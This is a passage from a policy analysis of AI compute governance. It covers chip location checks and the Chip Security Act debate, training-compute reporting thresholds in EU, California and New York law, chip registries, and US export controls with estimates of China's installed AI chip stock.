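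A government could instead order owners to retire chips without the feature, or to move them to sites that inspectors can monitor. Retirement would be expensive while old chips are scarce. An H100 that rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026 and cost 44 cents an hour to run earned about $20,000 a year after running costs if it was always busy. At those rents, compensating the owner of a million of them would cost up to $20 billion a year. Compensation would cost much less in a glut, so a government might wait to retire old chips until many were already unprofitable. Moving them to monitored sites would preserve most of their value but would require building those sites.

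CNAS's licensing proposal could make a later phase-out easier because a government could remotely retire chips that have the licensing feature, but it would not affect chips sold before the feature existed. RAND's approach would also leave older chips mostly as they are. RAND studied built-in mechanisms that could qualify new chips for an exemption from export controls, which would give chipmakers a reason to add them. Chips without the mechanisms would remain under the existing controls.

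The Chip Security Act also exempts most older chips, but covers some of them when they change hands. This is reasonable for a law against smuggling, because diverting a chip usually involves moving it to a new country or owner. But a chip smuggled into China before the rule took effect would not get a location check unless its user chose to install one.

### Objections to the Act

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, argued in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said that when he raised the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, they told him the company could do the tracking. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond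 to requests to confirm his account.

Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds is stronger evidence than Foster's account, because a company is unlikely to impose software on its customers if it thinks the software doesn't work. The objection is still partly right, since running the software on 100,000 GPUs with willing owners is a limited test. CSET recommended letting companies try different methods first. Regulators could then require the best one or keep the flexible approach. This would take longer but reduce the risk of putting the wrong feature in millions of chips.

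Occasional timed checks could help detect chip smuggling by showing that a server had not arrived where its buyer said it would be. US prosecutors allege that about $510 million worth of servers went to China through one intermediary's purchases in a few weeks of 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but the Act does not need real-time tracking to detect smuggling. The article also argues that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is correct, because no location check can identify the person using a rented chip.

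The cost of these mechanisms is uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the Commerce Department would need ten more staff and spend $12 million through 2031. That figure can help show whether the department can handle the work, but it leaves out what chipmakers and exporters would spend. The office does not count the mechanisms as a new mandate on business because it treats them as conditions of export licenses that companies already need. CSET judged the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial", and expected timed checks to be more cost-effective than physical inspections. Most of the cost of firmware mechanisms is likely to come from running the servers, keeping records and investigating failures. A feature that requires new silicon would also take up engineers' time and could cause an expensive delay, since a single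 Nvidia generation brings in tens of billions of dollars a quarter.

Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the tracking mechanisms could introduce weaknesses. Any program that communicates with an outside server gives attackers another target, and a fault in shared firmware could affect much of the chip stock at once. Some sensitive data centers also keep their machines off the public internet. The risk depends heavily on the mechanism. Nvidia has published the code of its monitoring program, which it describes as read-only, and says its chips have no kill switch. A licensing system would be riskier because an attacker who took control of it might be able to disable chips.

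The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, responds that the bill does not require GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches. The June text also directs the department to prioritize privacy and cybersecurity when it considers further mechanisms. These limits answer the objection to remote shutdown but do not guarantee that the location software will be secure. A separate problem is that Nvidia would have a conflict of interest if it checked its own customers. CSET's suggestion that a certified third party run the landmark servers would address this.

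The last objection is that tracking would push foreign buyers toward Chinese chips. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warned that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free". Its particular concern was a possible requirement to report what customers ran. Huizenga's versions no longer require a study of such reporting, although the June text still lets the department study other ways to prevent unauthorized use. Industry executives have also said that mandatory tracking would discourage exports, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*.

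In 2026 buyers had few alternatives because all advanced chips were scarce and Nvidia's were the most sought after. The objection would be stronger if chips were plentiful or if Chinese chips caught up. The June text lets the department waive the rules if they burden US competitiveness too much. A waiver would restart the wait for chips without location checks to go out of use, because chips exported while it was in force could lack them.

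## Reporting rules and compute thresholds

A government can require AI developers to report training runs on any chip, old or new, so the rule can take effect before anyone replaces hardware. Later, as faster and cheaper chips replace old ones, more developers can cross a fixed compute threshold.

### Current thresholds and start dates

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official copy of the text, still gave that figure as of July 27, 2026. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The notice must include an estimate of the compute and the method used to estimate it.

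These duties began on August 2, 2025, about a year after the EU published the Act. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) said that it could not fine developers until August 2026, and that models already on the market had until August 2, 2027, to comply. The Act therefore gives extra time to older models but not to older chips. A 2026 amendment postponed many rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit checks. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

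California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, three months after the governor signed it. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires every developer above the threshold to publish a report on each new model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Every three months, they must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

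New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version signed in December 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million (A&O Shearman, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*, 2026). An amendment signed in March 2026 dropped the cost condition and adopted California's two thresholds (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York allows only 72 hours for incident reports. The state has already opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1 (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

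The United States had a federal reporting rule for 15 months. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above a threshold, which was 10^26 operations for most models. It set a separate threshold for computing clusters, at 10^20 operations per second with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order showed this kind of reporting was workable, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a developer tried to cheat. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Unlike a reporting rule, a feature built into a chip stays in place when the law changes.

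The state laws could also be short-lived. In December 2025 President Trump signed another order seeking a single national AI policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53.

### How many chips it takes to cross a threshold

The Commission's guidelines include a formula for estimating training compute from hardware:

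training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × rated speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that the developer achieves in practice. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent utilization, a developer needs chips with a combined rated speed of 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The table shows how many chips that takes.

| Chip | Release year | Rated 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Chips for 10^26 FLOP | Chips for 10^25 FLOP |
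|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 257,000 | 25,700 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 103,000 | 10,300 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 32,500 | 3,250 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 14,300 | 1,430 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 800 |

The guidelines use the same speed for the H100 but round the A100's to 300 trillion, which would raise the number of A100s needed to 107,000. The B200's speed is for the version in ordinary eight-chip servers. The earlier estimate of Blackwell's 8-bit performance implies a speed of 2,500 trillion, at which about 12,900 Blackwell chips would be enough.

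Lower precision further reduces the number of chips needed, because the European Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of how many bits it uses. At 8 bits, about 1,800 Rubin chips (26 racks) could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. This assumes the developer still achieves 40 percent utilization, which may be harder at such high speeds.

The threshold has become even easier to reach because the total stock of AI chips has grown. The same 90-day run would have used almost 4 percent of Nvidia's installed capacity at the end of 2022, but only about 0.1 percent of the capacity of all AI chips sold by mid-2026.

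Cost has fallen more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of crossing a fixed threshold halves every 2.6 years and falls to a tenth in just under nine years.

Chip rental prices do not follow this trend smoothly. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilization. At the midpoint of one-year contract prices, that would have cost about $209 million in late 2023, $119 million in October 2025 and $165 million in March 2026. A chip shortage can therefore make a fixed threshold more expensive to cross for a while, though probably not for big developers that already have long leases.

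### Training, cluster and ownership thresholds

A government could base a reporting duty on a cluster's capacity or on the number of chips someone owns, instead of on training compute. The table uses 16-bit speeds to compare how these thresholds change in practice as chips improve. The ownership threshold of 10,000 chips is hypothetical.

| Threshold | With A100s (2020) | With Rubin chips (2026) |
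|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP of training, reached in 90 days | 103,000 chips | 8,000 chips |
| A cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second | 321,000 chips | 25,000 chips |
| Ownership of 10,000 chips | Owner needs 2.5 years to reach 10^26 FLOP | Owner needs 72 days to reach 10^26 FLOP |

Of the three thresholds, the one on training compute is closest to what most of these laws are about, a model's likely capability. It applies wherever the chips are and however many sites the developer uses. Its main weakness is that only the developer has the full figures. The EU guidelines accept an estimate with an error margin of 30 percent, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold.

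People can also disagree about which operations to count. The Commission wants developers to include the compute they use to generate private synthetic training data, even data they later throw away. But developers can leave out the compute used for failed experiments and for a larger "parent" model whose answers they used to train a smaller one. This technique, called distillation, can produce a capable model that is below the threshold. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million, but the amended definition of a frontier model does not mention them.

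With a cluster threshold, an operator can report before any training starts, and an inspector can check the hardware. But the 2023 threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s would have become outdated. The leading AI supercomputer in 2019 was rated at about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, 3.5 percent of the threshold. By March 2025 the leading one had reached 2 × 10^20, twice the threshold, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects 2 × 10^22 for 2030, 200 times the threshold. A cluster at the threshold could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days at 40 percent utilization. A developer willing to wait 90 days could use a cluster a third of that size and would not have had to report it as a cluster.

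An ownership threshold is the simplest to check, since an inspector only needs to count chips. It becomes weaker as chips get faster, because an owner just below the limit can do more computing without having to report. A government could avoid this by counting H100-equivalents instead of chips. The threshold would then behave like one on cluster capacity, and the number of owners above it would grow as hardware improved. Neither version covers a company that rents all the chips it uses.

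### Reviewing and indexing thresholds

All three current laws provide for some kind of review, but none has a formula that changes the threshold automatically. The EU has the strongest clause, which directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this without a new law. It could also add other thresholds, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

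California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this as a safeguard against the law gradually covering more developers than its drafters intended. But the department can only advise, and the legislature would have to change the threshold. New York's regulator will recommend updates each year from 2028. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by letting a state board update its definition of a covered model from 2027, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

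An indexing clause would raise the threshold every year by a set formula. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that kept pace with performance per dollar (1.3 times a year) would reach 3.7 × 10^26 after five years. If it followed the speed of the chips in leading supercomputers (1.6 times a year), it would reach about 10^27. If it followed the compute used to train notable models, which has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, it would reach 1.2 × 10^29. Indexing to performance per dollar would keep the cost of crossing the threshold roughly constant. Indexing to training compute would keep the law focused on the few largest models, but after five years it would exempt a model trained with a thousand times as much compute as the original threshold.

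New York's original $100 million condition would have worked as an index of the first kind. A 10^26 FLOP run on H100s at October 2026's average rent of $2.74 an hour would cost about $190 million. If prices then followed the long-run trend, the cost would fall below $100 million after about two and a half years, and the law would no longer have covered the run. A cost condition needs no review, but a developer's costs are harder for outsiders to establish than its chips, and a sudden rise in rents would bring more models under the law without good reason.

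The case for raising thresholds rests mainly on the cost of training and regulators' limited time. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, a 10^25 FLOP training run on H100s costs about $19 million, which many companies and some universities could afford. OpenAI used about twice that much compute for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. If dozens of ordinary models need the same paperwork as the most capable ones, regulators will have less time for the models that worry them most. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. California's legislators also said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

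The argument for a fixed threshold is that a model does not become safer when somebody else trains a bigger one. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help a person make a biological weapon, it can still do so when the leading models use a hundred times as much compute. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they make a model trained with the same compute more capable. SB 53's findings say that models behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risks and that legislators may then need to pass another law.

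It would make sense to keep a low, fixed compute threshold for notifying regulators of a training run, and a higher, regularly reviewed one for expensive duties such as testing a model thoroughly and protecting it from theft. A short notice costs little, and regulators would lose information about smaller runs if they raised the threshold for it. California and New York already come close to this approach, since their $500 million revenue condition spares smaller developers the heavier requirements. However, revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded startup with few sales could train a very capable model.

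### Registering chips

A chip registry, which records who owns each chip, could support any of these thresholds by showing who has enough hardware to cross them. An article in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, proposed a registry based on the serial numbers that manufacturers already put on their chips. Whoever ran the registry would update it when a chip changed hands, was damaged or left service. Anyone with a large number of chips would also have to register training runs in advance, describing the model they planned to train and how they would test it.

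In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed saving snapshots of models during training. This would require a similar record, because inspectors can ask for snapshots only from chips they know about. Shavit therefore also proposed monitoring the supply chain, so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips.

Registering new chips at sale is fairly easy because few companies make them. But at 2026 growth rates, a registry limited to new sales would take about two and a half years to cover 90 percent of the stock, the same as any other rule on new chips. To include older chips sooner, a government would need an inventory in which owners declared every chip they already had.

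Public information is far too patchy for an inventory of AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* drew on company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other sources, but estimated that it covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Owners know much more. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record which chips their customers use and for how long, for billing. These records leave out chips that companies run in their own buildings for their own use. Chipmakers' sales records could help, although the first buyer is often a server maker rather than the chips' final owner. An inventory could start with the largest data centers, where a few declarations would cover a lot of capacity, and then add smaller owners.

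Once the inventory exists, officials can check it the way nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Suppose owners declare 1 million chips at the start of a year, chipmakers sell another 400,000, and recyclers destroy 50,000. Owners should then have 1.35 million at the end of the year. If they declare only 1.31 million, 40,000 are missing. That is 3 percent of the total, and if the missing chips were H100s, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 73 days.

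Some gaps in the registry would have innocent causes, such as the replacement of chips. More than 30,000 GPUs passed through the 18,688 positions in the Titan supercomputer, so a registry that recorded only servers or positions would soon have been wrong about which chips were installed. Owners would need to report each replacement, including chips they returned under warranty. When a chip was sold, the registry could keep it in the seller's name until the buyer confirmed receiving it, which would give the seller a reason to make sure the buyer registered.

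An owner could cheat more easily by reporting that a chip had been destroyed and then selling it secretly, and the balance would still add up. To prevent this, a government could require licensed recyclers to record each chip's serial number and destroy the chip, and could inspect the recyclers. These checks would be worth the trouble only while old chips remained valuable enough to smuggle.

A registry of owners also does not show who is using the chips. Anthropic's agreement to rent all of Colossus 1 gave it the use of about 300,000 H100-equivalents without changing who owned them. SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to check their customers' identities. Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The warning level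 would have to differ by chip, since at 16-bit precision 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s but only 17 million on Rubin chips. A customer could avoid the warning by dividing the work among several cloud companies, unless the companies or a regulator combined their totals.

### Judging whether a reporting rule is in effect

A reporting law can take effect before the government has the information it needs, so two later dates are more informative than the effective date. The first is when the regulator first has a complete inventory of the developers, models, clusters or chips that the rule covers. The second is when someone independent of the company first checks a report against evidence such as power use, billing records or the chips themselves. The table compares the three laws by these two dates.

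| Law | Legal start | First complete inventory | First verified report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027, at the earliest, when older models must comply | No independent way of checking reported compute as of April 2026 |
| SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | No central list required | No outside audit required |
| RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | A public list of large developers, once they have registered | No outside audit required |

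The EU is best placed to reach the last stage, because since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and fine developers that do not comply. New York's list will cover only large developers, not their models or chips. The law, as published by the New York State Senate, requires these developers to renew their entries every two years, or sooner if ownership of a model changes.

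California is developing ways to verify reports. In September 2026, it passed two laws that set standards for AI auditors, but developers do not have to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). In November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would require independent testing and verification at every stage from training onward, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported. The recommendations are not yet law. The yearly review of SB 53's definitions must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered.

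Inspectors can test the accuracy of a chip inventory with a random sample. If 1 percent of the listed chips are not where their owners say they are, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But the sample cannot reveal chips that were never listed, so inspectors would also need sales records and other evidence, such as unexplained electricity use.

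Checking how the chips were used is harder. Ansari reports that in tests covering ten kinds of model, software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against a developer that disguises its work. For now, these methods can catch mistakes and careless omissions in a cooperative company's report, but a regulator could not rely on them to expose a company determined to cheat.

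## Export controls and the chips bought before them

A ban on selling AI chips to another country leaves the chips already there running, so its effect is the difference between the computing power the country has and what it would have had without the ban. That difference starts at zero and grows each year.

### How the gap grows

Suppose a supplier country with 100 units of computing capacity stops selling chips to a buyer country with 20. Without the ban, both stocks would grow by a factor of 2.5 each year. The table shows the buyer's stock if the buyer gets no new chips, and if its own factories and other sources let the stock grow by a factor of 1.5 each year.

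| Years after the ban | Supplier | Buyer without a ban | Buyer with no new chips | Buyer growing 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 250 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 625 | 125 | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 313 | 20 | 68 |
| 4 | 3,906 | 781 | 20 | 101 |

After two years, the buyer with no new chips has 16 percent of the capacity it would have had without the ban, and the slowly growing buyer has 36 percent. Without the ban, the slowly growing buyer would have reached its 45 units in about 0.9 years, so it is 1.1 years behind. After four years it is 2.2 years behind.

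The buyer still has all the capability it started with, so if 20 units were enough to train a dangerous model at the start, they still are four years later. Export controls are therefore better at keeping a rival behind than at denying it a fixed level of capability.

The buyer's pre-ban chips retire slowly at first. If every chip lasts six years and the stock was growing 2.5-fold a year before the ban, 84 percent of its computing capacity is still running four years after the ban, and 60 percent after five. The remaining capacity retires during the sixth year.

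### US limits on China since 2022

The United States began restricting exports of Nvidia's high-end chips to China in August 2022, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued broader rules on October 7, 2022, and tightened them on October 17, 2023. Several later changes tightened or loosened the rules.

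| Date | Change in US policy | Best Nvidia AI chip that China could lawfully buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on the A100 and faster chips | A800, later H800 |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to the A800 and H800 | H20, from 2024 |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Nothing as good as the H20 |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | H20, until China barred purchases |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for the H200 | H200, for approved buyers |
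| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | H200 in principle, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it |

The 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that Nvidia responded by slowing the links on the A100 and H100 and selling them in China as the A800 and H800. These chips could calculate about as fast as the originals. The 2023 rule set a much stricter limit on arithmetic speed. It also required licenses for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, which makes it well suited to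 inference.

In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that leading AI chips use, to its export controls (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). A month later it published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced and formally withdrew in November 2026.

The H20 ban lasted about three months (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China (The Independent, *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*). Chinese regulators then barred companies from buying the H20, apparently to promote domestic chips (Institute for Progress).

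President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms. Chips qualify if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, and an H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. An independent US laboratory must test each shipment, and a seller's total shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half its shipments of that chip to US customers. BIS still presumes it will refuse a license for faster chips such as Blackwell.

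In the months that followed, Chinese companies received few H200s. By May 2026 the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending in October. On November 17 it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

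### What China bought between rounds

Most of the compute that China lawfully bought from foreign chipmakers arrived after the first controls. The table gives ChinaTalk's estimates, which draw on Epoch AI's data.

| Period of sale | Chip | Number sold to China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
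| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| 2024 to 2025 | AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 |

Together with a few older AMD chips, these total about 463,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese companies bought 86 percent of that capacity after October 2022. The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, but it would have to be several times too low to change the pattern. A forecast that treated October 2022 as the start of the ban would have greatly underestimated the older stock.

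The H800s alone show how much a year's delay in closing a gap can matter. A developer with all 116,000, running them at 40 percent of their rated speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 25 days. In practice the chips were spread across many companies, and the H800's slower links between chips might reduce that efficiency.

The controls also made the computing power China could legally buy more expensive. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), or about $80,000 per H100-equivalent. A B300 costs roughly $40,000, or about $16,000 per H100-equivalent. The H20 was better value for inference, where its memory arguably makes it more powerful than an H100, but it was an expensive way to buy computing power for training.

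If these chips last five to nine years, the H800s from 2023 will wear out between 2028 and 2032, and the H20s between 2029 and 2034. Chips bought lawfully could therefore still be running long after the first controls.

### China's installed stock

ChinaTalk estimates that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, or 14 percent of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. More than a third of China's 2.8 million were located outside the country.

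| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk article estimated the total from how much computing Chinese AI services need and reached nearly the same figure. Neither method is precise, and the agreement could be partly luck. The supply estimate also doesn't subtract worn-out chips, but this error is small so far. Even if every A100 bought before October 2022 had failed, the total would fall by only 2 percent.

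Epoch AI's estimate for diverted chips is higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It assumes that more of the diverted chips were Blackwells. Public allegations, many not yet proven in court, account for nearly 300,000. Trade statistics also suggest that the total is large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

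In October 2026, Epoch AI also used customs data to estimate that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China, including the chips China made itself, and 72 percent in the United States. Ten percent of the 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026 would be about 3 million.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives a much lower share, just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but it leaves out diverted chips and the smaller Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI's central estimate for diversion would add about 3 percentage points, and ChinaTalk's figures for the smaller chipmakers would add another 1. The total would then be about 9 percent, close to the customs figure if the customs data capture most diverted chips. None of these shares includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

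China's official count is lower than ChinaTalk's. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites 788 × 10^18 operations per second at 16-bit precision in June 2025, or roughly 800,000 H100s. The research firm IDC expected about 1.05 million by the end of that year, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million inside China. An official count might well leave out diverted chips, which would explain part of the difference.

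These figures don't directly measure the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how much China would have bought without them. At the end of 2025, 1.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were inside China. If China would have had 20 percent of the total without the controls, the shortfall was 2.2 million, but if it would have had 10 percent, the shortfall was 200,000. Chinese chipmakers might also have sold less if Nvidia's best chips had been available.

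### Rents, resale prices and repair

Chinese owners who can't buy better chips have a strong reason to keep their old ones. H100 rents in China rose 20 to 30 percent between October 2025 and spring 2026, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30%* (2026). A system of H200s cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025. Over a year later, the used system was worth 3 million yuan, 22 percent more.

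Export controls probably weren't the main cause of those increases. Prices for one-year H100 contracts tracked by SemiAnalysis rose almost 40 percent over a similar period, and TrendForce's sources blamed more expensive components and a surge in Chinese demand for AI. Chinese rents weren't unusually high either. If the 80,000 to 90,000 yuan quoted by TrendForce, which includes rack costs, is the monthly price of an eight-chip server, each H100 rented for about $2 an hour, near the bottom of SemiAnalysis's range for March.

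Prices for diverted chips are better evidence of scarcity caused by the controls. Epoch AI notes that these chips could resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In the earlier comparison of an H100 with a B300, a 50 percent rise in the B300's capital cost would raise the rent needed to justify replacement from $8.15 to $9.10 an hour. Doubling the capital cost would raise it to $10.06. Nebius charged $9.50 in October 2026, so at that capital cost even an owner short of power would keep the H100. Chinese rents may differ, but a large premium on new chips is a reason to keep old ones in any country.

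Scarcity also makes repairs more worthwhile. An H100 rented out all year at $2 an hour earns almost $14,000 after running costs of 44 cents an hour, so any repair that costs less than that pays for itself within a year. But ChinaTalk says that Nvidia would not service large clusters of diverted chips, and that it is unclear how easily other engineers could repair them. Those chips might have shorter lives than similar chips elsewhere, even though their owners have more reason to keep them.

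### When the controls take effect

On one view, export controls matter only once the chips bought earlier fall behind. The H800 is a version of a 2022 design, so if its frontier life matches the median of 3.9 years, the 2023 controls would have begun to limit China's best developers around 2026.

Epoch AI found that China's share of the world's compute was already falling by the end of 2025. It fell because compute was growing faster elsewhere, and the gap began widening well before Chinese companies had to retire any chips. The effect on Chinese models is harder to see, partly because developers did not have to rely on H800s. An analyst at the research firm Omdia said Chinese companies were still training on cutting-edge Nvidia chips, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

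In 2026, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, came close to its server limit and paused new subscriptions, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. US developers were short of chips too, so this is weak evidence that export controls were the cause.

The opposing view is that Chinese developers can close the gap before their old chips become a serious handicap, by using compute more efficiently, renting it abroad and buying domestic chips.

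Efficiency has helped Chinese companies adapt. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes how they process many requests together and split the stages of inference between different machines. But US developers can use the same techniques, and if both sides become twice as efficient, the ratio of their effective compute stays the same. Efficiency matters more for reaching a fixed level of capability, because it lets a country with old chips get there sooner. The strong models that Moonshot and DeepSeek released don't prove that old chips are enough, since Chinese developers also had access to new ones.

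### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Renting chips offset the controls more than efficiency gains did, at least until November 2026. It was the largest source of compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, and it gave Chinese companies access to newer chips than they could legally import. Chinese companies lease about 65 percent of data center capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times.

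The developer's distance from the data center matters little in a training run, because the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data center. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use this compute for large training runs, citing the delay in sending data over long distances, but this objection is weak. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in 2026 that Moonshot had accessed high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

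For years, BIS said its export rules didn't cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent of their rated speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. BIS also added license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies.

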